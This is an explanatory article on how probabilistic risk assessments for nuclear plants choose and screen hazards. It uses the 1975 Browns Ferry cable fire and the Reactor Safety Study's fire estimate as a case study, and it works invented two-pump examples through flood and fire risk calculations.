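# Incomplete hazard identification in probabilistic risk assessment, and failures that spread between systems

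## How a risk assessment decides which hazards to include

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex installation, such as a nuclear power plant, will have a serious accident and how much harm would follow. Analysts list the ways an accident could begin and develop, estimate how often each would happen, and add up the results. For a reactor, the main result is usually the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. Regulators use such figures when judging whether a change to a plant is safe enough. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has encouraged PRA in all its regulatory work since 1995, as Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues recount in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2017), better known to engineers as NUREG-1855.

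A risk assessment adds up the risks from a list of hazards (sources of possible harm), so a hazard missing from the list in effect counts as zero risk. Fires and burst pipes are easy to miss because they often start in equipment that has no safety role and then disable several safety systems at once.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

The field's standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer fills one line of a table, with a scenario s, its probability p and a measure of the damage x. The risk is the whole table:

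R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) argues against the shorthand "probability times consequence", because multiplying can give a rare catastrophe the same score as a frequent nuisance. The paper instead represents risk as a table of scenarios, with the probability and consequence of each. Without the probabilities, the table describes only the hazard, which is a source of danger, and not how likely it is to do harm.

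Each line of the table stands for a category of scenarios, so "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. The table also depends on what the person filling it in knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said beforehand that reaching in for his mail was not risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. Similarly, an analyst who has not thought of a burst pipe will not count it as a risk.

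Critics had already made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, an early and much disputed PRA of American reactors from 1975. They argued that the possible scenarios are infinite and any list is finite, so the scenarios to worry about are the ones not on it. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point about method but rejected the inference that nobody should build reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same limitation. That reply is fair, though it does not follow that every alternative has an equally large gap. They proposed adding one more line to the list, s with the subscript N+1, for "other" scenarios that the analysts had not thought of. This makes the list logically complete, but someone still has to estimate how likely the "other" category is.

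### Two pumps and a flood

A hypothetical plant can illustrate the calculation. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and in this plant either of two pumps, A and B, can supply the cooling water. About once a year, a transient (a disturbance such as a turbine trip) shuts the reactor down, and the fuel needs cooling. Each pump fails one time in a thousand when it is needed.

The transient is the initiating event, the first disturbance in the accident sequence. An event tree starts from it and moves forward in time, splitting at each safety function according to whether that function works. This tree splits only once, because the plant either gets cooling water and is safe, or gets none and the core is damaged. A fault tree works back from a failure to its causes. The *Canonical Concepts Reference* from EPRI (the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body)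 describes it as a top-down failure analysis using Boolean logic. The fault tree here has "no cooling water" at the top, and below it an AND gate joining "pump A fails" and "pump B fails". If both pumps drew power from a single switchboard, an OR gate would add "switchboard fails" as another possible cause of "no cooling water".

From the two trees analysts extract the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. The two-pump plant has one: a transient happens, A fails and B fails. Take away any of the three and the core survives. If the pumps fail independently, the frequency is

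1 per year × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ per year,

or once in a million years.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) gives the general rule as p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A), and redundant equipment helps only to the extent that p(B given A) stays small. If the same fitter puts the wrong grease in both pumps, they may both fail. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several components fail and defeats the redundancy. If one pump failure in twenty has a cause that also stops the other pump, p(B given A) is about 0.05 and the pair fails roughly fifty times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Operators' mistakes can share causes too. Drouin and colleagues suggest that analysts who screen out sequences should not multiply the probabilities of several human errors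 to get a joint probability below 10⁻⁵ without studying in detail how the errors depend on one another.

In the same example, a water pipe that serves the washrooms runs through the room where both pumps stand. Once in ten thousand years it bursts, and the flood trips the plant and disables both pumps. The washroom supply is a peripheral system, one with no assigned safety function, and the water's route across the floor is the propagation path from it to the pumps. The pumps share a spatial dependency, a link that exists only because of where they stand and appears on neither pump's wiring diagram. The flood is a minimal cut set by itself. Its conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage once the initiating event has happened, is 1, compared with one in a million for the transient. The flood therefore contributes 10⁻⁴ a year to the core damage frequency, a hundred times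 as much as the transient.

The next table compares the yearly rate of core damage accidents in three versions of this invented plant. In each version, any one working pump is enough to prevent core damage. In the last version, the flood reaches only one of the two rooms.

| Design | From the transient | From the flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, one room | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
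| Three pumps, one room | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | about 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two pumps, separate rooms | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

With the flood included, adding a third pump cuts the total by about one per cent, and moving a pump next door cuts it by a factor of about ninety. An analyst who left out the flood would see only the first column of results, where the third pump looks like a thousandfold improvement and moving a pump looks like a waste of money.

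### Building the list

Analysts usually start from an existing list of hazards. Drouin and colleagues print a generic NRC list of about 40, from aircraft impacts and avalanches to wildfires, including mussels, clams and fish that accumulate in cooling-water intakes. EPRI's *Screening and Prioritization* draws on a catalogue of about 50 natural hazards, 12 man-made ones and 6 others. Such lists prompt analysts to consider hazards they have never seen at their own site, but they give much less help with detail. The single entry "Floods (internal)" on the NRC list covers every tank, pipe and valve in the plant, including the invented washroom pipe. Drouin and colleagues therefore warn in a note under the list that it may not include every hazard to consider, and that the analyst has to examine the plant and its surroundings for others.

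In the older American literature, a study of "internal events" may not cover fires inside the plant. In 1990, Bohn and Lambright's *Procedures for the External Event Core Damage Frequency Analyses for NUREG-1150* grouped earthquakes, fires and floods as "external events", and this included a fire in a cable tray inside the plant. These events were, in effect, external to the models of equipment failure that analysts had built first. Drouin and colleagues instead sort hazards by where they start, so they class internal fires and floods as hazards inside the plant.

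A second source of entries is operating experience, which includes records of accidents and near misses at the plant itself and elsewhere. When a design is new, analysts draw on experience with other systems. Paté-Cornell notes that the US Navy's early submarine reactors supplied the best available experience for the first nuclear power plants. However, operating experience adds a hazard to the list only after it has caused trouble somewhere. Experts can also identify events that have never happened, but they have biases, and some of them, in Paté-Cornell's phrase, "may not even know what they do not know". She aims only for a set of scenarios as complete as knowledge of the problem allows.

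Analysts find most spatial dependencies during a walkdown, an inspection in which they check the drawings and the model against the plant as built. In the procedure that Bohn and Lambright describe, the team first reads the plant's safety report and design documents, takes the positions of important components from the layout drawings, and uses the fire-protection documents to mark out zones and barriers. Six to eight specialists in the various hazards and at least one analyst who knows the fault trees then visit the plant for two or three days. After the visit, the analysts reuse those fault trees, with computer help, to find the areas where a single fire or flood could matter. A walkdown is impossible for a reactor that hasn't been built, so Drouin and colleagues rely instead on interviews with the vendor and its engineers about the assumed layout.

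### Screening

Studying sixty or seventy hazards in detail would cost more than any operator will spend, so analysts screen the list, dropping hazards they judge too rare or too mild to matter. In the United States, the PRA standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS) sets the rules for screening. The criteria below come from Drouin and colleagues, who worked with the standard's 2009 edition. ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) has since replaced that edition.

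Analysts first apply qualitative criteria. They may drop a hazard if it neither shuts the plant down nor harms equipment that would help to control an accident. They may also drop it if it cannot occur close enough to affect the plant, such as an avalanche in a desert, or if another entry already covers it. A hazard may also be dropped if the core would survive the period under study, typically 24 hours, and continue to survive afterwards without special measures. Analysts apply each test separately to full power, low power and shutdown. Other countries use similar tests. For example, Golovchuk and Van Opstal (2018), in *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium*, considered severity, speed of development and distance before frequency.

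Bohn and Lambright allowed analysts to drop events that the plant's original safety report had considered and excluded. Drouin and colleagues later rejected meeting the design rules as a reason to drop a hazard, because its calculated core damage frequency may still be too high to justify leaving it out.

Numerical criteria deal with what is left. The main ones are these:

| What analysts may drop | Limit | Further condition |
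|---|---|---|
| An initiating event | Below 10⁻⁶ a year and below 10% of the CDF from internal events | Core damage would need at least two separate sets of safety equipment to fail independently of the event |
| An initiating event | Below 10⁻⁷ a year and below 1% of the CDF from internal events | The event neither damages the core directly nor bypasses or breaches the containment |
| An initiating event | Below 10⁻⁸ a year | None |
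| A flood scenario | Flood frequency for the area × worst-case conditional core damage probability is below 10⁻⁸ a year, or below 1% of the CDF from internal floods | None |
| A fire compartment | CDF below 10⁻⁷ a year and large early releases of radioactivity below 10⁻⁸ a year | All dropped compartments together stay below 5% of the CDF from fire |
| An external hazard at the severity the designers planned for | CDF below 10⁻⁶ a year, or frequency below 10⁻⁵ a year with a conditional core damage probability below 0.1 | Demonstrably cautious estimates; milder and more frequent versions must pass as well |

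The condition in the first row is meant for cases like the flooded pump room. At 10⁻⁴ a year, the invented flood is far too frequent to drop under any row. If the pipe burst at a frequency of only 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, the flood would meet both limits in the first row (the transient gives this plant a CDF from internal events of 10⁻⁶, and 10% of that is 10⁻⁷). It would still fail the condition, because the burst itself disables both pumps and leaves nothing to fail independently. The last row is meant to prevent a different mistake, in which analysts show that the greatest conceivable flood is very rare but overlook the hundred-year flood.

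Deciding which hazards to include depends on knowing what each hazard can reach. For a first pass, analysts often use a bounding analysis, which assumes that every fire or flood in an area destroys everything there and that sprinklers and drains don't help. This is pessimistic about the equipment listed for that area, but it doesn't account for water that runs into a room nobody connected with the flood. For that reason, Drouin and colleagues make knowledge of the layout, confirmed by a walkdown, part of the basis for dropping an area.

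Small omissions also add up. If analysts drop thirty hazards (again an invented example) because each has a core damage frequency (CDF) just under 10⁻⁶ a year, each decision looks reasonable, but together the hazards could contribute as much as 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. That is three times the entire result if the rest of the model gives 10⁻⁵. The real sum would probably be much lower, since screening estimates are meant to overestimate, but testing hazards one by one doesn't ensure this. Drouin and colleagues therefore add a cumulative limit to the individual ones, under which everything analysts drop should total less than about 5% of the final CDF. With a final CDF of 10⁻⁵, that leaves 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all thirty hazards, or an average of under 2 × 10⁻⁸ each. The cumulative limit also stops analysts from dividing one large scenario into pieces small enough to drop.

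Fixed thresholds cause more difficulty as plants get safer. If a new design has a calculated CDF of 10⁻⁷ a year, a single hazard excluded for falling just below a threshold of 10⁻⁶ could contribute nearly ten times as much risk as everything in the model. Solar flares, meteorites and volcanic super-eruptions then need careful assessment, and *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (Gaussa, Kuhns and Fiely, 2026) examines these cases for newer reactors. There is also little international agreement on where to set the thresholds. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) found a wide variety of criteria in use for external hazards. It also observed that these hazards now make up a larger share of the remaining risk, because operators have fixed many of the weaknesses inside their plants.

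### Out of scope, screened out, or never thought of

Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about what a model leaves out, as opposed to the values inside it. Drouin and colleagues divide it into a known part and an unknown part. The known part includes hazards outside the agreed scope and hazards that analysts have screened out. It is useful to distinguish these because both add zero to the total, but the zero means something different in each case.

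A hazard outside the scope may have no estimate. Some plants have no earthquake PRA, and some models cover only full-power operation, not shutdowns. Analysts also leave out effects they do not yet know how to model, such as those of ageing or company organisation. An omission does not matter if the decision does not affect the missing part. For example, changing a rule that applies only at full power does not change the shutdown risk. Otherwise, the operator can extend the model, narrow the proposal to what the model covers, or use a cautious estimate to show that the missing part is too small to affect the decision.

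Analysts should record the reason for screening out a hazard, and often an upper limit, so that a reviewer can check the decision and a later analyst can reopen it. A plant modification can invalidate that reason, and Drouin and colleagues want analysts to review the screening again each time they use a PRA to support a modification.

Hazards that nobody thought of leave no such trace. Kaplan and Garrick proposed to estimate their "other" line with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

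p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here φ is the frequency of unlisted scenarios, and the evidence E is that none has happened in all the years of operation. As an illustration, suppose unlisted accidents arrive at random, so that the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). Over 1,000 reactor-years, that chance is about 90% for a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and 99.9% for 10⁻⁶. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish the two frequencies, and the answer depends mostly on p(φ), the probabilities the analysts assigned to values of φ before considering the evidence. As Kaplan and Garrick point out, a new scenario that occurs is added to the list. The count for "other" therefore stays at zero however many unlisted scenarios have occurred. A record of how often analysts have had to lengthen the list would be more informative.

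In *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, a preprint from an organisation that campaigns for public awareness of hazardous technology, Wortman and Kee (2022) argue that engineers cannot assign a probability to unknown failures, because a probability rests on what engineers know when they calculate it, and they cannot use that knowledge to describe when an unknown failure will first occur. The disagreement is largely about what a probability is. Kaplan and Garrick treat it as a degree of belief, which a person can have about whether the list of hazards is incomplete, whereas Wortman and Kee tie it to the engineering information available.

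One example comes from the South Texas Project nuclear plant. On 18 December 1995 an electrical fault shut down Unit 1 from full power, and three of its 57 control rods, all in fuel of a new design, stopped about six steps (under three inches) short of the bottom. The rods had passed their test after the last refuelling, but the test timed their fall only to the point where braking begins. Investigators found that fuel assemblies were becoming prone to buckling after some time in the reactor. Engineers had not known about this problem in reactors of this type, so no PRA could have included it. The shutdown still worked because the designers had given the rods more capacity than they needed to stop the reaction. Drouin and colleagues also rely on margin, together with monitoring, feedback and corrective action, to deal with the unknown part of completeness uncertainty.

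### When an incomplete total is a lower bound

It is tempting to say that a PRA with missing hazards must understate the risk. Wortman and Kee do say so: in their view quantitative risk analysis produces optimistic estimates unconditionally. That is too strong. Call the true frequency of everything omitted O, and the net overestimate on everything included B. Then

estimate = true frequency + B − O.

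The risk from omitted hazards, O, cannot be negative. If the figures for the included hazards are correct or too low, their total error, B, is zero or less, and the estimate is a lower bound on the true risk. If those figures are too high, the estimate is below the true risk only when O is larger than B. In that case, because O is unknown, nobody can tell from the total alone whether it is too high or too low.

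Overestimates are common but uneven. Drouin and colleagues report that models for fires, external hazards and shutdown can be deliberately much more pessimistic than those for ordinary equipment failures. Fire analysts, for example, do not always count every system that could help, because they would have to trace the route of every cable that serves it. It is valid to add such results together, and the sum may well exceed the true frequency even if a few hazards are missing.

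An overestimate that happens to cancel an omission still leaves a misleading model. In the two-pump example, if the analysts miss the flood but put each pump's failure probability at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the core damage frequency from the transient comes to 10⁻⁴ a year, almost exactly the true total of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. According to that model, a third pump in the same room would cut the risk a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁶ a year. The owner would buy the pump, but core damage accidents would continue at 10⁻⁴ a year, nearly all of them caused by the washroom pipe.

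## The Browns Ferry cable fire and the Reactor Safety Study, 1975

The Reactor Safety Study was the first full PRA of commercial nuclear plants. Its draft, circulated in August 1974, gave no figure for the risk from large electrical fires. Seven months later, such a fire disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The study was still under revision, and its final report had to estimate how much risk the draft had missed.

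### The study and its two plants

In the mid-1960s the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, asked a contractor how often a reactor would have a catastrophic accident. The contractor estimated between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ times a year, which even the AEC did not believe. Officials attributed the large error to common-cause failures (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400*).

The AEC tried again in 1972 on a much larger scale. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. His team wanted to estimate the risk to the public from reactor accidents realistically and compare it with familiar risks such as air crashes and dam failures. They modelled two plants in detail, a pressurised water reactor at Surry in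 Virginia and a boiling water reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980.

The team used physics to narrow the search before drawing any event trees. A large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, and the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), printed as Appendix XI of the study, goes through the places where fuel could melt. The reactor core matters most, because the spent fuel pool holds only about 5% as much radioactivity on average, and about 16% just after refuelling. Fuel in the core melts only if it produces heat faster than the cooling systems remove it. The team recognised only two ways this could happen: a transient, or a loss-of-coolant accident in which a break drains the cooling water and the emergency systems fail to replace it.

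The Reactor Safety Study drew event trees from these two starting points, and its fault trees covered several thousand components for a typical sequence. The analysts checked the fault trees against failure reports in AEC files. They estimated aircraft crashes, turbine fragments and natural hazards separately and expected none of them to add much to the risk. They had no method for estimating the probability of sabotage, and they left out neighbouring chemical works and munitions traffic because few sites have either.

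The Reactor Safety Study estimated a core melt frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in 20,000 years for a single reactor. Its Executive Summary gave the uncertainty in accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

The split into transients and losses of coolant covers nearly every way fuel can overheat, because fuel cannot melt without a heat imbalance. But it does not identify everything that could cause the overheating. A cable fire would enter the trees as an ordinary transient, even though the same fire could also cut off the systems meant to respond to it. The draft Reactor Safety Study considered this possibility, but only qualitatively. It judged that a fire in or near the cable area was unlikely to start, that firefighters would contain it, and that the separation between cables would probably prevent a large release even if the firefighters failed.

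### The fire of 22 March 1975

Browns Ferry had two working reactors, Units 1 and 2, which shared a control room. Both were boiling water reactors like the one at Peach Bottom. Cables ran from the control room into a spreading room directly below, and from there to equipment all over the plant. At noon both units were at full power, and two electricians were sealing air leaks in the spreading room, according to a critical account of the fire published by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (CCNR).

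The fire started at a leak in the wall between the spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building. Workers had broken through a sealed opening there to add cables for a design change. The plant's ventilation keeps the spreading room at a slightly higher pressure than the reactor building, so air flows through any gap in that wall. The NRC's bulletin to operators, *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*, explains that the workers were using a candle flame to check for this airflow through a temporary seal before they installed the permanent one. The flame set fire to the temporary polyurethane seal, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014).

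The fire went through the wall with the draught, spread along the cable trays in the reactor building and burned for over six hours. *An Electrical Cable Fire at the Quad Cities Nuclear Plant* (Lochbaum, 2014) describes how the insulation burned away until bare conductors touched each other or the metal trays and shorted out. Emergency pumps started without a command from the control room. About half an hour after the fire began, the operators shut down Unit 1 by hand, and Unit 2 a few minutes later.

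Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of its. The next table shows what happened to the main equipment on Unit 1, with details from the NRC's analysis in Appendix XI.

| Unit 1 equipment | Effect of the fire | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal system for removing decay heat | Lost | Operators used other means |
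| High-pressure injection | Lost | Still out of service after about 26 hours |
| Steam-driven pump for isolation cooling | Lost the controls for its valves | Crews were preparing to run it on steam from an auxiliary boiler |
| Standby liquid control pumps | Lost electric power | Crews repaired them in about 3.5 hours |
| Eleven relief valves | Operators kept control of only four, then lost those too | Crews restored control in 3 hours 50 minutes |
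| Control rod drive pump | One pump kept running | It supplied water throughout |

Heat from the fuel was still boiling off the water in the reactor. The control rod drive pump, which normally supplies the mechanism that moves the control rods, kept adding water, but while the pressure was high it could not replace the water as fast as it boiled off. The operators opened the four relief valves that still worked, releasing steam into a pool of water in the containment and lowering the pressure below 350 pounds per square inch (about 24 atmospheres). At that pressure a condensate pump, part of the steam cycle for generating electricity, could supply the rest of the water needed.

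About five and a half hours into the fire, the controls for those four valves failed as well. Low-pressure pumps were then useless until crews restored control. The fuel survived largely because of two pumps that were not part of the emergency cooling systems. A model that included only safety equipment would have omitted both how the accident started and how it ended.

### Fire in the final report

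The US Environmental Protection Agency, one of about 90 organisations and individuals who commented on the draft, cited Browns Ferry as evidence that the study needed to examine failures with a shared cause more thoroughly. In response, the Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a core melt, given this fire, and multiplied it by the frequency of such fires.

The dangerous period was the one without working relief valves. The authors estimated that the crew would then have had about two hours to get more water into the reactor. For most repairs they assumed that the chance of not finishing within t hours is

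P(not finished) = e^(−t ln 2 / m) = 2^(−t/m),

where m is the median repair time. Getting the steam-driven pump running has a median of 1.5 hours, so the chance of failing to do it in two hours is 2^(−2/1.5), or about 0.4. The four options that the authors thought workable were these:

| Option | Chance of failure within two hours |
|---|---|
| Run the steam-driven pump from the auxiliary boiler | 0.4 |
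| Open a bypass that roughly doubles the flow from the control rod drive pump | 0.3 |
| Repair the standby liquid control pumps | 0.4 |
| Keep or regain control of the relief valves | 0.06 |

They gave no credit for two other repairs, which had not succeeded a day later. The core would melt only if all four options failed:

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.06 ≈ 0.003.

American plants of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years with one such fire, a frequency of 5 × 10⁻³ a year. Multiplying this by the probability that such a fire would lead to core melt gave a core melt frequency from fire of about 10⁻⁵ a year. For the period after crews had restored the valves, the result was only 4 × 10⁻⁷.

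NRC concluded that fire added about 20% to the risk from all other causes. Because this was well within the study's uncertainty range, NRC considered the overall assessment still valid, provided the Browns Ferry fire was typical of large electrical fires. It acknowledged that the calculation applied only to Browns Ferry and recommended collecting data on fires and building a general model.

The calculation was a reasonable first attempt, but the 20% figure is very uncertain. Some of the uncertainty comes from rounding each result to one significant figure. Keeping another digit gives about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or more than a quarter of the risk from other causes. The repair times matter much more. When the authors lengthened three of them by half, the result rose to 5 × 10⁻⁵, as much as the risk from everything else in the study combined, and when they shortened the same three by the same factor,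 it fell to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The frequency of fires is no more certain. One event in 200 reactor-years is compatible, at 90% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about one in 4,000 reactor-years to one in 40.

The Reactor Safety Study also treated the repairs as independent, because plenty of staff were available to work in several places at once. But those staff would have been working in the same smoke, with the same damaged wiring and the same managers, and the study left out this common cause of failure. The study's formula gives a 63% chance that the last relief valves fail if no repair succeeds. If the shared conditions had a one-in-twenty chance of stopping every repair, the core would melt in about 0.05 × 0.63, or 3%, of such fires, which is ten times the study's figure. The yearly frequency would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, three times the total from all other causes. The one-in-twenty figure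 is invented, but nothing in the study's calculation rules it out.

A result inside the error band does not show that an omission was harmless, because the band describes uncertainty only about the causes in the model. Adding a missing cause would move the whole band upwards. At 20% the shift is small, but it could matter to an owner deciding between another emergency pump and better fire barriers.

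### The Lewis review and EPRI's reply

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study's presentation gave a misleading impression of certainty and completeness. The NRC responded by appointing seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The reviewers endorsed event trees and fault trees and wanted the NRC to use them more, but they were much more critical of the study's numbers.

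Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) held in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that no set of trees can be complete in the mathematical sense, but that analysts can demonstrate, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. Kaplan and Garrick published a similar position three years later. The reviewers did not think the Reactor Safety Study had demonstrated this for fires, earthquakes or accidents that begin with human error, and they were "unconvinced" that such events contributed negligibly to the risk.

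Lewis and his colleagues could not tell whether the total was too high or too low. The study had probably underestimated common-cause failures, but it had also used cautious regulatory assumptions throughout and given little credit for the kind of improvisation that had saved Browns Ferry. They were certain only that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary. Saul Levine, who had run the study from day to day, was already starting work in the NRC's research office to fill the gaps, and this work came to include a fire PRA project at Sandia National Laboratories.

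EPRI, the industry's research body, compared the Lewis review with two reviews of its own from 1975. The reviews generally agreed, except on accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down and on whether the study's totals were too high or too low. EPRI concluded that if the study had understated the risk, it had done so by a factor of less than 4. It found that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

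EPRI's reply answers the suspicion that the errors reviewers had identified might add up to a gross understatement. The total also stays within EPRI's bound when the Browns Ferry fire is added, but only if the repairs were fairly independent. Adding the fire only doubles the total, even with the longer repair times. Including the invented chance that smoke stops every repair raises it to slightly more than four times the original, which exceeds the bound. EPRI also conceded the reviewers' main complaint, since error bars too narrow by a factor of 13 are a serious fault in a risk study.

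A bound on optimism covers only the errors that somebody has examined, so the reply provides little information about hazards that neither set of reviewers had thought of. The reply also makes fire look more important. If the core melt frequency from everything else was too high by a factor of 12, the better figure is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The fire estimate of 10⁻⁵ would then be more than twice everything else combined, unless the fire estimate was too high by a similar factor. EPRI may have been right that the total was pessimistic, but the study would still have been misleading about what to fix.

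Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, judged the study much more favorably in a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes. He said that after forty years, there were no important accident sequences it had failed to capture. This can be reconciled with the 1978 criticism because fires usually lead into sequences that Rasmussen's team had already included, such as a transient followed by a loss of cooling. The team had missed how often a single fire could cause most of the failures in a sequence.

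### The rules that followed

Since February 1971, the general design criteria in American regulations had required designers to place safety equipment so as to limit the effects of fire, and to use noncombustible materials wherever practical. The NRC's review group on the fire, which included Levine, wrote in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) that many things that by then seemed evident had not been evident when the plant received its permits. That is fair for the electrical behaviour of burning cables, but less so for the danger of holding a flame against combustible foam.

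The repairs took more than a year. When the NRC published its safety evaluation in March 1976, both reactors were still shut down with their fuel removed. New guidelines on fire protection followed that May. In November 1980 the NRC issued binding requirements, the best known of which is Appendix R, for plants that had started operating before 1979. It requires operators to keep one set of the equipment needed for a safe shutdown free of fire damage. Where redundant cables share a fire area outside the containment, operators can separate the two sets with a three-hour fire barrier. If they install fire detectors and automatic suppression, they can instead use a one-hour barrier or 20 feet (six metres) of space free of combustible material.

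These rules specify distances and walls, and do not depend on estimates of how often fires start. They would have helped with the shared pump room in the earlier example. But many plants were already built, and moving thousands of cables was impractical, so operators asked for exemptions or relied on workers to operate equipment by hand during a fire. In 2004 the NRC offered a voluntary alternative based on National Fire Protection Association standard 805 (NFPA 805), which lets an operator use a fire PRA to show that departing from the prescriptive rules adds little risk. The results of fire models now affected whether a plant had to spend money on barriers, so their accuracy also mattered commercially.

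### How analysts model fire now

The standard method is *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities* (2005), usually known as NUREG/CR-6850. Analysts start by dividing the plant into compartments, mostly along walls and floors that would hold back a fire. They also check for doors, dampers and gaps that fire or smoke could pass through.

They then identify the cables that each pump, valve or instrument in the model needs, and find the compartments and trays those cables run through. This work is slow and expensive, but it provides the cable locations that a safety system's wiring diagrams leave out. Two pumps at opposite ends of a building can depend on cables in the same tray.

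A damaged cable can cut off power. It can also send a false command when conductors short against each other, causing a valve to close or a pump to start when it shouldn't. Analysts call this a spurious operation, and they estimate its probability from tests in which researchers burn cables and record the electrical signals.

For each fire scenario, the analysts multiply four numbers and then add up the scenarios:

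fire CDF = Σ (ignition frequency × severity factor × non-suppression probability × conditional core damage probability)

Analysts estimate the ignition frequency from records of past fires. They take a rate for each type of equipment and divide it among the compartments according to how much of that equipment each contains. The severity factor is the fraction of those fires that grow hot enough to damage something beyond the item that caught fire. The non-suppression probability is the chance that neither people nor sprinklers put the fire out before that damage occurs. For the last term, analysts take the PRA for internal events, mark everything the fire has damaged as failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining equipment and the operators fail to prevent core damage.

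The two-pump plant can show how this works. With the pumps in separate rooms, its CDF was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Suppose now that the power cables for both pumps pass through one switchgear room, which contains 20 of the plant's 600 electrical cabinets. Cabinet fires occur at about 0.03 per reactor-year across a whole plant, close to the value in *Nuclear Power Plant Fire Ignition Frequency and Non-Suppression Probability Estimation* (2015), an update by the NRC and EPRI. The room's share is

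0.03 × 20/600 = 10⁻³ fires a year.

The other values are invented. One fire in five is severe enough to damage cables overhead, and each such fire reaches pump A's cables 10 minutes after detection and pump B's after 30 minutes. The fire brigade puts out fires at a rate of 0.1 per minute, so the chance that a fire is still burning after t minutes is e^(−0.1t). That is 0.37 at 10 minutes and 0.05 at 30 minutes. If every fire also trips the reactor, the room contributes the following:

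| Damage | Frequency (per year) | Conditional core damage probability | CDF (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cabinet only | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pump A's cables as well | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Both pumps' cables as well | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about 10⁻⁵ a year. This one room contributes nine times as much as the rest of the model, even though the owner has already separated the pumps. Nearly all of the room's contribution comes from the one fire in a hundred that lasts long enough to reach both sets of cables.

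The total depends heavily on how much the analysts know about the room. If they haven't traced pump B's cables and cautiously assume that any fire reaching the first tray destroys them, the total becomes 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. If they assume the cables run somewhere else, it becomes 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, about a thousand times lower. Spurious operation can matter as much. Suppose the first tray also holds the control cable for a valve in pump B's water supply, and damage to this cable closes the valve three times in ten. A fire that reaches only the first tray then has a conditional core damage probability of 0.3, and the total rises to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

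### Do fire PRAs overstate the risk?

Many people in the nuclear industry think these models overestimate risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association in the United States, argued in *Roadmap for Attaining Realism in Fire PRAs* (2010) that the models predicted serious fires more often than American plants had experienced them. This is plausible because the estimate for each scenario is a product of several factors. If an analyst sets each of four factors at twice its true value to be safe, the result is sixteen times too high.

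Later work by the NRC and EPRI has supported part of the complaint. Their joint study of heat release from electrical cabinets (NUREG-2178, 2016) replaced the 2005 values with a more detailed set, which gives smaller fires for many cabinets. They revised the method again in NUREG-2230 (2020), after reviewing records of cabinet fires and judging that roughly seven in ten developed slowly enough for staff to interrupt them early. The earlier method had assumed that cabinet fires start growing towards their peak immediately. Changes of this kind can greatly reduce the calculated CDF. In the switchgear room above, raising the suppression rate from 0.1 to 0.15 per minute cuts it from 10⁻⁵ to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶.

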